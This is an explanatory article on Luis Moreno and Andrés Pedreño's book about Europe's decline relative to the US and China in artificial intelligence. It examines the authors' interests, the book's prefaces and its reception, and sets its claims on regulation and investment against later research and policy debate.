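# "Europa frente a EE.UU. y China": Luis Moreno and Andrés Pedreño on Europe's decline in the age of artificial intelligence

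## The book, its authors and its reception

*Europa frente a EE.UU. y China* ("Europe versus the US and China") is a 2020 book by the Spanish economists Luis Moreno Izquierdo and Andrés Pedreño Muñoz. They argue that the European Union has fallen behind the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) and in digital platforms, such as search engines, marketplaces and app stores, which gain value as more people join them. They also argue that the Union regulates AI but has done little to build it.

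When the book came out, American companies ran most of the platforms that Europeans used every day, and China had developed its own. The EU had influenced the digital world mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law that has applied since May 2018 and limits what organisations may do with personal data. In February 2020 the European Commission set out plans for rules on AI, which led to the AI Act, in force since August 2024. Moreno and Pedreño wrote between the two laws and were sceptical of the Commission's approach. Their book has fourteen chapters, each with its own proposals, according to the Rafael del Pino Foundation, a Madrid foundation that announced a debate on it.

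### The authors

Pedreño is a professor of applied economics and was rector of the University of Alicante from 1993 to 2000. According to UNO Magazine, he then spent four years as chief executive of Universia, a university network with ties to Banco Santander, and has produced more than fifty books and specialised publications. His entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists him as director of Alicante's institute of international economics from 2005 to 2014.

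By the end of 2018 Pedreño was also on the expert committee for the Spanish government's white paper on AI and big data, according to University of Valencia Science Park's *Andrés Pedreño and Javier Plaza present today in the Science Park* (2018). The event was the launch of an ebook on the economics and law of the two technologies, which Pedreño wrote with Javier Plaza and to which Moreno contributed. Plaza, a professor of civil law and the University of Valencia's data protection officer, sat on the same committee. At the launch, Pedreño and Moreno were to argue for AI in business and name the "essential active policies" they wanted, while Plaza was to explain what the law required. The 2020 book develops the economists' half of that project at far greater length, but has no lawyer among its authors, although a good part of its complaint concerns regulation.

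Moreno came to the subject through research on tourism and transport. He is a full professor at the University of Alicante and now directs its research group on the economics of innovation and artificial intelligence (ECO-IA). His journal articles include a 2015 study of how the internet changed the pricing of European low-cost airlines, a 2018 study of AI and Airbnb prices in the Valencia region, and a 2020 paper that uses machine learning to predict where Spain will have too many tourists. These applied studies of digital markets are narrower than the continental comparison he and Pedreño attempt in the book, but the book is the work highlighted on his university profile.

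Moreno and Pedreño were also both involved in UniMOOC, the university's programme of free online courses, which Moreno directed. It drew more than 500,000 registered users from over a hundred countries and had Google and Banco Santander as patrons. UNO Magazine describes Pedreño as a pioneer of such courses in Spain through UniMOOC.

### Pedreño's business in AI

Pedreño's direct commercial interest in the book's subject predates the book. He is the founder and president of 1MillionBot, an Alicante company that started in 2018 and sells chatbots, virtual assistants and AI consulting. In August 2019 the company raised €1.5 million at a total valuation of €8.5 million, according to Gutiérrez (2019), *1MILLIONBOT RAISES €1.5M FOR ITS IA AND CHATBOTS PROJECTS*, on the blog of the deal adviser Baker Tilly. Gutiérrez called the round atypical because the investors were clients themselves or came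 from sectors where chatbots had good prospects, such as banking, health and insurance. Pedreño also chairs the technology company IT&IS and founded Torre Juana, a campus for AI and other technology businesses that dates from January 2019. He co-founded AlicanTEC, a non-profit association that promotes Alicante's digital economy.

Much of 1MillionBot's business comes from the public sector. In October 2024 the company won a national computing prize from the Spanish computing society and the BBVA Foundation. In *Discurso de agradecimiento en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios*, Pedreño Muñoz (2024) said that it had worked for more than thirty universities and over a hundred town councils, and had helped the United Nations Development Programme address gender violence in Central America, Nigeria and Kuwait. Its main product, Millie, works with any advanced generative model, so 1MillionBot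 can sell a layer on top of other companies' systems. The company's success depends more on how quickly European offices, councils and small firms adopt AI, and on whether governments pay for them to do so, than on whether Europe trains its own leading model.

In March 2024 Pedreño opened a national congress on AI in nursing in Elche, near Alicante. Información (2024), the province's daily newspaper, reported that he named Europe's great challenges as controlling, managing and optimising AI; opening it to small and medium-sized firms; developing tailored solutions for companies and public administrations; and training people to use it. Seven months later, in the prize speech, he presented almost the same list as the five challenges that 1MillionBot's technologies and services address. 1MillionBot's company history uses much of the same vocabulary to describe its move into generative AI from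 the end of 2022. The talk came more than three years after the book, so it does not show how he and Moreno reached their conclusions in 2020, but it does make it hard to separate Pedreño's views as an economist from his role as company president when he speaks about what Europe needs.

Moreno's position is different. *Economics of Innovation and Artificial Intelligence (ECO-IA)*, the research group's own page at the University of Alicante, lists ten funded projects, nine of them sponsored by the European Commission. The earliest of them began in November 2020. Such grants give an academic no obvious motive to attack Brussels.

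### The two editions

The same university page gives the Spanish edition's year as 2020 and its publisher as Amazon, which usually means that authors have used the company's self-publishing service. The English edition probably came out the same way, since its Spanish ISBN starts with the same digits. If so, unlike Moreno's journal articles, the book did not go through academic peer review. Self-publication is little guide to whether an argument is sound, but it does mean that the book's figures and comparisons need checking against other sources before anyone relies on them.

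The English edition, *Europe vs USA and China*, followed on 1 June 2021 as a 460-page paperback, according to a listing by the American bookseller Magers & Quinn (2021). Its subtitle is *How to reverse decline in the age of artificial intelligence*, whereas the Spanish subtitle referred to preventing decline. Within a year, the authors or their translator had gone from presenting decline as a threat to Europe to presenting it as already under way.

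### The prefaces

The English edition has two prefaces. The first is by Vinton Cerf, who designed the basic protocols of the internet with Robert Kahn in the 1970s and so lends authority to a book on digital technology. The bookseller Buscalibre misspells his name as "Cern" in its listing for *Europe vs USA and China*.

Cerf's support is more measured than his reputation might lead a buyer to expect. In the first half of the text he reports the authors' view that Europe's response to digital technology has been regulatory, driven by concern for privacy, ethical abuse and perhaps lost jobs. They worry that regulators have held back new applications while trying to protect people from "real or imagined harms". Cerf compares the combined result of this regulation and the weak transfer of research from laboratories into products to a fallen soufflé, which only a radical response can rescue. He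 then turns to Facebook's former motto, "move fast and break things", which he considers "justifiably discredited" as a whole, though he defends its first half. He argues that global competition calls for quick and broad exploration, with open sharing of failures as well as successes, and he associates American and Chinese success with a willingness to take risks that recent European practice has lacked. He reminds readers that the industrial revolution had its roots in Europe and asks for "new freedoms and support" for European business and research, but he names no law that the EU should repeal or amend.

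Cerf was a vice-president of Google when the English edition appeared. The European Commission had fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases between 2017 and 2019, and the company had much to gain from lighter European regulation. Google had also supported the online courses that Moreno directed, and 1MillionBot lists Google among the companies it has worked with. None of this shows that Google had any part in the preface. But Cerf worked for one of the companies whose dominance the book describes, so his sympathetic preface is not an outsider's assessment.

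The second preface is credited to J. C. Díez, very likely the economist José Carlos Díez. He teaches at the University of Alcalá, writes a column for the digital edition of *El País* and was formerly chief economist at the brokerage Intermoney, according to *José Carlos Díez*, a biography from his speaking agency, Thinking Heads. His tone is much warmer than Cerf's. He writes that few authors combine academic standing with experience of founding companies, and he values the book's critical tone because it comes from people who have felt the lack of support for digital business and the exhaustion of academic research. Díez treats their business experience as a qualification, though it could also be seen as a conflict of interest.

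He also calls the EU a victim of its own policies and of its reluctance to leave its comfort zone. In his account, the coronavirus crisis again exposed Europe's backwardness, while Asia emerged as the leader of the digital economy. He warns that unless Europe changes direction, it will be overwhelmed by "creative destruction", Joseph Schumpeter's term for the replacement of old firms and industries by new ones. He wants an "intelligent administration" to promote regulation, and social policies to protect those who lose from the change. This is consistent with Economipedia's *José Carlos Díez*, which places him among the neo-Keynesians, economists who want government to act where markets fail.

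Díez may also have had a stake in one of the authors' companies. 1MillionBot lists a "JC Diez" on its board. Zonebourse's *José Carlos Díez Gangas*, an entry in a French-language investor database, links a man of that name, who founded the venture-capital firm LUA Gestión in 2020, to One Million Bot SL, the company's formal name. A companion entry, Zonebourse's *Celia Sanchez*, gives the length of the connection as four years. The database gives the same figure for some of his ties at LUA Gestión, so the count probably starts in about 2020, shortly before the English edition. Such databases make mistakes, and the identification is based on a name. If it is correct, one of the two people who introduce the book to English readers was a business associate of one of its authors, and the booksellers' text of the preface does not mention this.

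### Reception

Moreno gave a seminar on the book in Salamanca on 11 December 2020. The largest recorded public event for the book was a round table in Madrid a year later, on Tuesday 14 December. The announcement omits the year, but the weekday fits 2021. The Conexus Foundation and the Paul VI Foundation supported the event, which people could attend in person or online.

Pedreño spoke for the authors. The other speakers were Miguel Álava, director of Amazon Web Services Iberia, the Spanish and Portuguese arm of Amazon's cloud-computing business; Iñaki Berenguer, co-founder and chief executive of CoverWallet, a company that sells insurance to small businesses online; and Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the French bank Natixis. Jordi Sevilla, a former Spanish minister, moderated. García Herrero knew China professionally, Berenguer had built a technology company,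 and Álava worked for an American supplier of the computing infrastructure on which many European companies already depended. None of the speakers came from a data protection authority, a consumer group or the European Commission, the bodies best placed to defend the rules that Moreno and Pedreño criticise.

The Rafael del Pino Foundation said in its event announcement that the book had stirred "a great deal of debate" in the media, on social networks and in webinars over the preceding months. It named no article, broadcast or critic. Organisers say such things to attract an audience, so the claim needs better evidence than the announcement.

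Independent criticism is scarce. A search of Información and Alicante Plaza, two news outlets in the authors' province, found no review of the 460-page book, though one may exist in the national press. Pedreño himself has received press coverage, including Información's report from Elche and an interview by Manuel Buitrago in the newspaper *La Verdad*, headlined with his remark that people are creating AI without really knowing how human intelligence works. This coverage shows that editors regard him as an authority on AI, but it is not a critical assessment of the book.

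A University of Alicante staff blog lists the Spanish edition and its Kindle version in its section *Inteligencia artificial*. The entry includes a heading for quotations and interesting ideas to reuse, but has only a blank page reference under it. Other books on the blog have long extracts under the same heading.

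## Why the authors think Europe fell behind, and what they propose

Moreno and Pedreño trace Europe's weakness in AI to its shortage of large digital companies, which they blame largely on policy. In their account, decades of poor economic policy left Europe unprepared for the digital economy. Overregulation (*sobrerregulación*), meaning rules whose harm to innovation outweighs the protection they provide, made new services harder to launch. Universities and laboratories turned too little of their research into products, a failure of technology transfer. Young companies lacked the money to grow, and skilled people left. Without enough large digital companies, Europe depends on foreign technology, which the authors see as a threat to jobs and the welfare state.

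Two papers that Moreno wrote with colleagues cite the book and explain several of these steps in more detail. *Una nota sobre el estado de la inteligencia artificial en España* (Moreno-Izquierdo, Navarro-Navarro and colleagues, 2022), a note for the Madrid economics foundation Fedea, draws on the book to explain why Europe trails. The continent has no technology giants and too little finance for start-ups. Its governments have historically made decisions and investments separately, so companies miss the savings that come with a large home market. Bureaucracy and regulation slow or even harm experimental digital businesses. All these weaknesses are worse in the south and east, so the note describes a double technology gap (*brecha tecnológica*), one between Europe and the two leading powers and another between the most innovative European countries and the rest, including Spain. The Madrid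 think tank Real Instituto Elcano, in *Innovar o morir* (2023), also found the EU very uneven, but still counted it among the world's leaders in innovation.

The missing companies matter to the welfare state because of the taxes they would pay. In *Un índice para medir la apuesta de los países por la inteligencia artificial*, the economists Peretó-Rovira, Moreno-Izquierdo and Pedreño-Muñoz (2020) argue that companies must ultimately create most of the value and jobs, and that their taxes pay for new public programmes. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology that changes almost every industry, as steam power and electricity did. They write that steam gave England economic leadership and that later technologies passed it to the United States. They also cite a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that the United States and China would take 70% of the gains from AI, though they call such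 projections premature.

On this view, Europe would pay foreign suppliers for AI and lose the profits, wages and tax revenue that come from making it. But the three economists also say that a general-purpose technology brings an industrial revolution only when smaller improvements extend it to other industries. A country can make many of those improvements with imported technology. The history they tell therefore supports spreading AI quickly through firms and public services at least as well as it supports building AI at home.

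### Why digital markets have few winners

The standard economics of platforms explains why even a modest delay could do Europe so much harm. A platform becomes more valuable as more people join, which economists call a network effect. Ten users of a messaging service can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Serving one more user costs almost nothing. A company that spends €50 million on software has spent €50 per user if it has a million users, but only 50 cents per user if it has a hundred million. Those users also generate data, which the company can use to improve search results or recommendations and attract more people.

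Leaders can still be displaced. People can use several apps at once, extra data helps less and less, and TikTok won a huge audience long after Facebook did. But a challenger usually needs a lot of money and a lot of users quickly, and both are harder to get in a divided market.

A simple example, not from the book, shows why. Suppose a product costs €50 million to develop and €2 million to launch in each legally separate market. Launching in one large market costs €52 million in total. Launching in all 27 EU member states, each a separate market, costs €54 million on top of development, or €104 million in total. A Spanish company could launch only at home for €52 million, but Spain has roughly a tenth of the EU's population, so the company would have far fewer customers to recover that money from. An American company would also have to spend €54 million to launch across the EU, but by then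 it may have recovered its development costs at home, and it arrives with revenue, users and data.

"Overregulation" can mean that Europe has too many different rules or that its rules are too strict, and the same numbers help illustrate the difference. Suppose a single EU law added €10 million to the cost of development but cut the cost of each launch to €500,000. Reaching all 27 countries would then cost €73.5 million instead of €104 million, but launching in only one would cost €60.5 million instead of €52 million. A strict common rule can therefore help a company that wants to expand across the EU while burdening a small one that is just starting out.

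By the early 2020s, Europe had become dependent on foreign technology companies. According to the European Commission, American companies managed more than 90% of European data, and fewer than 4% of the leading online platforms were European. These figures are not from the book. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, quoted them in the 2022 yearbook of CIDOB, a Barcelona think tank.

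Renda's account of how Europe fell behind only partly fits the authors' argument. He writes that when the internet took off, Europe followed the United States in leaving it almost free of regulation. The platforms then grew rich partly because they could avoid many of the rules on copyright, competition, employment and tax. If Renda is right, European digital regulation did not cause Europe to fall behind at first, though it may have made recovery harder. Scarce finance and divided markets would have to explain more of the early loss.

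### Companies, talent and money

According to Peretó-Rovira and two fellow economists, Moreno and Pedreño name two keys to success in AI. One is the growth of new companies from a first product into a large international business, along with an environment that encourages people to start them. The other is the supply of talent. The three economists used these ideas to build an index that compares sixteen countries on thirteen indicators. They gave companies and employment half the total weight because they thought other rankings undervalued business.

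| Country | Education and universities (25%) | Government and society (25%) | Companies and employment (50%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 21.3 | 22.8 | 31.1 | 75.2 |
| United States | 15.3 | 19.0 | 24.3 | 58.6 |
| United Kingdom | 16.9 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 50.8 |
| Germany | 18.6 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 49.9 |
| France | 16.1 | 16.9 | 12.8 | 45.8 |
| Spain | 15.6 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 42.2 |

Singapore and Israel came second and third, ahead of the United States, and Italy came last with 41.1. All seven European countries in the sample, even Spain and Italy, scored higher than the United States on education. Germany finished 8.7 points behind the United States overall but 9.4 points behind on companies and employment, which more than accounts for the overall gap. The economists note that American industry makes up for its shortage of science and technology graduates by hiring foreigners. On these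 figures, Europe's talent problem is less a lack of training than a lack of companies that can employ people.

Some of the indicators are odd. The economists measured public interest in AI by Google searches, and China came first, although it has blocked Google's search engine for years. They judged the size of AI companies by the share with more than 50 workers, a measure on which Vietnam beat the United States. But even if China had scored zero for public interest, it would have dropped only to second place, behind Singapore, so the Google searches do little to explain Europe's poor result. The weight given to companies matters more, and because it comes from the economists' theory of innovation, a reader who doubts that theory has less reason to trust the ranking.

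The book also claims that venture capital investment in the United States and China was ten times Europe's. Peretó-Rovira and colleagues repeat the claim without making clear whether it refers to the two countries combined or to each separately. "Combined" seems the safer reading, judging by figures for AI alone, none of which come from the book. Moreno-Izquierdo and colleagues cite a 2017 McKinsey estimate that put corporate research and venture capital in AI at $23 billion in the United States, $12 billion in Asia and $4 billion in Europe. McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe's AI adoption* put private investment in AI in 2020 at $24 billion in the United States, $10 billion in China and $4 billion in Europe. In both sets of figures, the other two together invested almost nine times as much as Europe.

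The later totals support the claim less well. From 2020 to 2024, according to McKinsey, private investors put $300 billion into AI in the United States, $62 billion in Europe and $58 billion in China. By then, Europe lagged mainly behind the United States in private investment, although these figures omit government funding, which matters a good deal in China.

Moreno-Izquierdo and colleagues report that the American government spent more than $5 billion on AI in 2020, about $4 billion of it on military AI. The European Commission planned to spend at least €1 billion a year from the EU budget between 2021 and 2027, all of it on civilian AI. The EU budget alone therefore roughly matched American public spending on civilian AI, before counting what member states spent. The Commission's larger target was €20 billion a year from all European sources, including €13 billion from private investors.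 Moreno-Izquierdo and colleagues say that Europe's most important gap with the United States and China may be its lack of a lively investment scene for advanced technology.

### What the book covers

According to the Rafael del Pino Foundation, the book's fourteen chapters mainly cover historical policies, regulation, investment in research and development, digital innovation ecosystems, start-ups and their trouble with scaling, education policy, attracting, developing and retaining talent, and the role of public administrations. Apart from regulation, most of these subjects concern things that governments could do more of, such as funding research or improving schools, so the book's programme is broader than a call for deregulation.

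One chapter examines how the digital economy challenges economic theory, including ideas about prices, finance, open knowledge and work. Textbook economics has well-known difficulties with all of these, whatever the authors' own answers are. In a competitive market, the price of a product should fall towards the cost of making one more unit. For software that cost is close to zero, so a company that charged only that much would never recover its development costs. Many platforms charge their users nothing and earn money from advertisers or sellers instead, so a competition authority looking for high prices can miss a monopoly.

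Finance is a related problem because a bank can take a factory as security for a loan, but a young software company may own little besides its code. It therefore needs investors who will buy shares and accept a high risk of losing everything. This matters more in Europe, where companies rely more on banks than American companies do. Open knowledge is hard for economists to account for because any number of people can use a free online course without using it up, and economic statistics record little of its value when nobody pays. In the labour market, software can replace some tasks and create demand for others, and a platform can organise thousands of drivers or couriers without employing them.

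### The proposals

The clearest short account of the book's proposals is in Díez's preface, which the Australian bookseller Readings reproduces. He writes that the authors explain why talent, digital ecosystems and regulation by an "intelligent administration" should become "a state business". That phrase is probably a literal translation of *asunto de Estado*, a matter of national importance that should remain a priority when the government changes. Peretó-Rovira and colleagues apply the Spanish phrase to Britain, where members of parliament from all parties formed a group on AI in 2017. They complain that Spain's parties had no agreement on AI.

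On talent, Moreno and Pedreño recommend changing education policy to prepare workers for an economy built on AI. They admire Canada, which set aside 125 million Canadian dollars for collaboration between its leading AI centres and offered permanent residence to entrepreneurs, researchers and graduate students in valuable fields. They also describe South Korea's plan to train more than 5,000 engineers and other technical specialists. In his 2024 talk to nurses in Elche, Pedreño said he wanted computing to be taught from primary or secondary school. The Canadian example most closely matches the problem in the index, because it gives skilled people a reason to stay.

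South Korea also offers an answer to the shortage of finance. Its ministry for small firms and start-ups created a venture capital fund with $3 billion in 2018 alone, according to Peretó-Rovira and colleagues. They cite the fund as an example of national strategy and don't propose that Europe copy it, but the example shows that they are far from wanting to leave everything to the market.

An innovation ecosystem, in this literature, is a network of companies, universities, investors and public bodies that share knowledge and money. Moreno-Izquierdo and colleagues want Spain to build more of them, partly to improve technology transfer. They cite research that found Spanish companies in an innovation network had better innovation results. They also admit that nobody has a good general method for measuring the effect of these networks, because the networks differ so much and researchers evaluate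 them in such different ways. Successful companies may also be more likely to join a network in the first place, so the proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity with governments might suggest.

By 2022 Moreno and his colleagues were also recommending specialisation. They saw no prospect of a highly competitive Spanish technology industry in the near future, and thought the country's best short-term option was to use AI to renew industries in which it was already strong. They pointed to growing interest in AI in banking and tourism. A better hotel booking system, for example, would make Spain more productive without giving Europe a rival to Google. This advice is compatible with the book's complaint that Europe lacks technology giants, but the two call for different policies, and a government with limited money would have to choose between them.

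Pedreño and Moreno's interest in ordinary companies predates the book. In the ebook *Big Data e Inteligencia Artificial*, by Moreno Izquierdo, Iranzo Cabrera and colleagues (2018), the two covered AI's effects on different industries and on employment, and its uses in small and medium-sized firms. Plaza's legal section also covered what still needed regulation.

Social protection is harder to attribute to the authors. Díez calls for it in his preface, but he is speaking for himself and does not list it among their recommendations. It does fit their argument. If new technology destroys jobs before it creates better ones, a government that wants people to accept the technology will need to support those who lose out. That support would depend on the same tax revenue that the authors fear Europe will lose.

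### What kind of regulation?

Moreno and Pedreño complain about overregulation, but their other statements do not suggest that they oppose all regulation of AI. Moreno-Izquierdo and colleagues cite the book for the view that the EU leads only in rule-making, through what the law professor Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Companies often find it simpler to follow EU rules everywhere than to sell different versions of a product, so those rules spread abroad. Moreno and his colleagues accept that this leadership gives Europeans more digital privacy, but object that it does not close the technology gap.

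Pedreño went further in Elche on 8 March 2024, five days before the European Parliament approved the AI Act. According to Información, he said that regulation was necessary and had to be effective, and that a human must make the decision whenever a fundamental right is at stake. He said AI could help diagnose a disease, but a human should review the result. He also warned that Spain would harm itself if it did not keep health data secure.

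The EU's GDPR already contained something close to his main demand. It gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. By 2024, at least, Pedreño objected more to how Europe writes and applies its rules than to their existence. This is weaker evidence of his views in 2020, though Plaza's part in the 2018 ebook suggests that Pedreño had accepted the need for some regulation by then.

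His model of good regulation was organ donation, where he said Spain leads the world because its rules are clear, simple and practical. But Spanish transplant specialists have usually given more credit to organisation than to the law, above all to the trained hospital coordinators who identify possible donors and speak to their families. Countries with similar consent laws have had much lower donation rates. If the specialists are right, Europe would need both simpler AI rules and capable public bodies to apply them, which is closer to the "intelligent administration" in Díez's preface than to deregulation.

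## Where others disagree, and what the evidence shows

The writers discussed here address the same questions as Moreno and Pedreño's book but do not set out to reply to it. Most wrote in 2025 or 2026, when the GDPR had applied for at least seven years and the AI Act was in force. They disagree about whether regulation caused the technology gap and whether Europe needs its own leading AI companies. By late 2026 there was also enough evidence to ask whether the decline that Moreno and Pedreño feared had happened.

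### Did regulation cause the gap?

Two Spanish academics took different sides in the same 2025 issue of the law journal *Revista de Privacidad y Derecho Digital*. Pablo García Mexía (2025), in *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación*, argues that the EU will not be able to compete with the United States and China while it stays focused on regulation. He directs the journal and is director of digital law at the firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. He counts more than 100 EU digital laws and more than 270 regulators, and cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI rules will cost a company with more than 50 workers at least €100,000. He also cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to which 60% of European companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment and 55% of small and medium-sized ones see it as their biggest.

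García Mexía still calls public intervention indispensable, and wants the state to insure people against the harm that innovation can do. He objects to the breadth of the AI Act, which applies across the whole economy. He draws on the legal scholar Martin Ebers to argue that the Act addresses the risks of AI without considering the benefits, defines AI too widely and could expose a company to two punishments for the same act. He prefers narrower rules and points to California, whose governor vetoed a general AI safety bill in September 2024 after signing more than a dozen specific ones. He also holds up as a model Switzerland, which decided in February 2025 to regulate AI sector by sector and ranks first in the Global Innovation Index.

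These examples are weaker than they look. Switzerland has led that index since 2011, so a 2025 decision cannot explain its success. Its data protection law is also close to the GDPR. California passed a safety law for the most capable AI models a year after the veto, and the leading companies stayed.

García Mexía's figures on Europe's position have a similar problem. Of the world's 100 largest technology companies, 61 are American, ten Chinese and nine from the EU. Between 2008 and 2021 the EU produced 147 "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, and 40 of them moved abroad, 32 to the United States. That is a serious loss, but the figures do not show why the founders left. They could just as well have been seeking investors or customers as escaping regulation. Most of those years came before the GDPR applied, and all of them before the AI Act.

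Luis Bouza García (2025), in *La construcción del dilema entre innovación-regulación*, describes the choice between innovation and regulation as a story that serves large technology companies. Bouza García, a political scientist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, studied what companies and other organisations told the EU in consultations on digital rules and disinformation between 2018 and 2024. In his view, Silicon Valley has persuaded Europeans to equate innovation with its platforms, although medicine, energy and transport are at least as inventive. He notes that Google has for years spent more on lobbying in Brussels than any other company. Moisés Barrio, a Spanish specialist in digital law, also denies that regulation kills innovation.

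Bouza García is particularly critical of co-regulation, in which the law sets general duties and the industry helps work out the details. Almost 1,000 participants joined the launch of the EU's code of practice on AI, but several later complained that the process had favoured the powerful. His method, a close reading of a few dozen passages, can show how companies argue but not whether a rule reduces investment. An argument that serves Google's interests may also be correct. His findings may even support Moreno and Pedreño's case. If American companies shape the rules, they may well find them easier to follow than a small European rival would.

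The GDPR came too late to explain why Europe had no Google of its own, and the AI Act came too late to explain why OpenAI was American. In its 2017 competition decision against Google, the Commission found that the company had dominated internet search in nearly every European country since 2008, ten years before the GDPR applied. Facebook had two billion monthly users by June 2017, also before the GDPR applied. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than two years before the first bans in the AI Act took effect in February 2025.

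Companies can react to a law before it applies, which complicates the timing. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and proposed the AI Act in 2021. Europe also had a data protection directive from 1995, which each member state turned into its own national law. But American platforms grew in Europe under those laws too, and regulators could impose only weak penalties. Moreno and Pedreño also blame decades of earlier economic policy. The dates don't rule this out, but the charge is so broad that it is hard to test.

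Regulation could still make catching up harder, and there is some good evidence on this. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used a method called difference-in-differences to compare venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. If deals fell by 20% in Europe and by 5% in America, for example, they would attribute the extra 15 points to the law, assuming the two markets would otherwise have moved together. They found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal by about 40%.

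Those are large effects, but the data end in September 2018, only four months after the law began to apply. Some investors may have waited to see how regulators would behave. European venture investment reached a record in 2021, so the GDPR did not stop it from growing, though it might have grown more without the law.

The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably handled data badly, which the law was supposed to stop. American developers with European users also had to follow the GDPR, so the study is better evidence that the law discouraged new products than that it put Europe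 further behind. Together, the two studies support the complaint that overregulation holds back newcomers, but they don't show that it caused the gap.

### Build AI or use it?

Moreno and Pedreño want Europe to have large digital companies, partly because of the taxes they would pay. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, June 2026) is a much darker version of their argument. It imagines the next five years through two fictional friends, a French official at the European Commission and a German founder who has moved to Silicon Valley. In their scenario, American companies dominate AI software and China dominates robots. European unemployment rises, welfare costs grow and tax revenue falls, until interest and repayments on French public debt take up more than 12% of the budget. An American AI company buys up struggling European manufacturers.

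The story in *Europe 2031* ends with an ultimatum from Washington, which demands control of ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, from the Dutch and threatens to cut off Europe's access to American AI. China also makes threats. Moreno and Pedreño worry about foreign technology too, and the story adds the possibility that a supplier could use Europe's dependence against it.

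It is fiction, so the bad outcome it describes is not evidence of what will happen. Its most useful part may be the running count of computing capacity, which Juijn and colleagues measure by the electricity that AI data centres can draw. Between early 2025 and March 2031, the United States goes from 17.3 gigawatts to 219.9, and Europe from 1.4 to 17.8. Europe's capacity grows almost thirteenfold, but the United States still has about twelve times as much. Europe could therefore invest heavily by its own past standards without closing any of the relative gap.

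The remedies come in an epilogue, where the French official, by then living in New Mexico, regrets that Europe did not create special zones for data centres, with permits in three months instead of two years, or ally with other medium-sized powers such as Japan, Canada and South Korea. She also recommends the Danish labour market, where companies can dismiss workers fairly easily but the state supports and retrains them. She would have invited American companies to build many of the data centres, because European companies could not build enough. She thinks having the machines on European soil would have given Europe something to bargain with.

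This programme differs from building European giants, and it would solve only some of the problems the 2020 book describes. Data centres bring construction work and some local tax, but most of the profit would still go to their American owners. Europe would also still need American chips and models to use them. The official herself is unsure that any politician could have passed her reforms and survived politically.

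Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE University in Madrid, thinks Europeans are worrying about the wrong AI race. In *La oportunidad de Europa en inteligencia artificial*, Dans (2026) accepts that Europe is badly placed to build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, because building them depends on capital and computing power. But he argues that a company may change very little by buying access to an excellent model. Someone still has to connect the model to the company's data, decide who may do what, record exceptions and make sure the system learns from its results. Dans says people now do much of this by hand for each customer. He expects lasting value to go to whoever turns that work into a reusable product, and thinks Europe's industrial knowledge and experience of governance suit it to the task.

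This has some precedent in the German company SAP, which became one of Europe's most valuable technology companies by selling software that runs other companies' accounts, orders and stock. Pedreño has already made a similar business bet with 1MillionBot. But nothing keeps the American model companies out of this market. They also sell agents and business tools, and they can change the price of the model a European competitor depends on.

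Open models could reduce that risk, because companies can download them and run them on their own machines. In *La ventana de difusión en la inteligencia artificial*, Pablo-Martí, Kaszowska-Mojsa and Santos (2025) studied the "diffusion window", their term for the delay between a leading closed model and an open one of similar quality. This differs from the usual meaning of diffusion, the spread of a technology through companies and public services. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and BLOOM, a comparable open model from an international project with strong European leadership, followed 26 months later. The three researchers put the delay for GPT-4 at four months, until Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 nine days before OpenAI announced GPT-4.1.

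If the window is closing, Europe can wait a few months and get much of the benefit without paying to join the race. Pablo-Martí and colleagues therefore advise Europe not to copy American scale. They want long-term funding for open projects and a public computing network for universities and start-ups, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. They also expect the AI Act to help, since open models are easier for outsiders to inspect. They see Europe's leadership in rule-making as something to build on, unlike Moreno and Pedreño, who saw it as poor compensation for Europe's weakness in technology.

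Their dates make the trend look neater than it was. Meta's own researchers wrote that a large gap remained between Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the four-month figure is too short. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model when it came out, so the nine-day lead is also a poor comparison. Pablo-Martí and colleagues call their work descriptive and admit that the window could widen again if training costs keep rising or companies restrict access. Two of their main examples of open models also came from Meta, an American company that could stop releasing its models openly.

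How much Europe needs its own frontier models depends largely on whether it can count on access to foreign ones. If it can, most of the gains should come from using AI well. If it can't, some domestic capacity is worth having even if it costs more and its models are somewhat worse than the world's best, much as a country might pay to keep its own steel industry.

### Has the decline come about?

In late 2026 the EU's adviser on industrial AI agreed with much of the book's diagnosis. Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive whom the Commission had appointed as special envoy, gave its president, Ursula von der Leyen, his recommendations on 30 November. He had planned to report in March 2027 but did so early because AI was advancing so fast, according to CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026). A Danish news report, B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at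 komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), quotes his view that Europe is "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI but can still gain a great deal from applying it.

Snabe gave Europe 12 to 18 months, which headlines treated as a deadline for catching up. Euronews' *Enviado de la UE estima que Europa tiene 12-18 meses* (2026), for example, presented it as the time left to narrow the gap with the United States and China. In the passage B.T. quotes, the more modest goal is to create "momentum and direction" in industrial AI within that time, so that Europe can be among the leaders in responsible development and use. Europe could meet that deadline without having a single frontier model.

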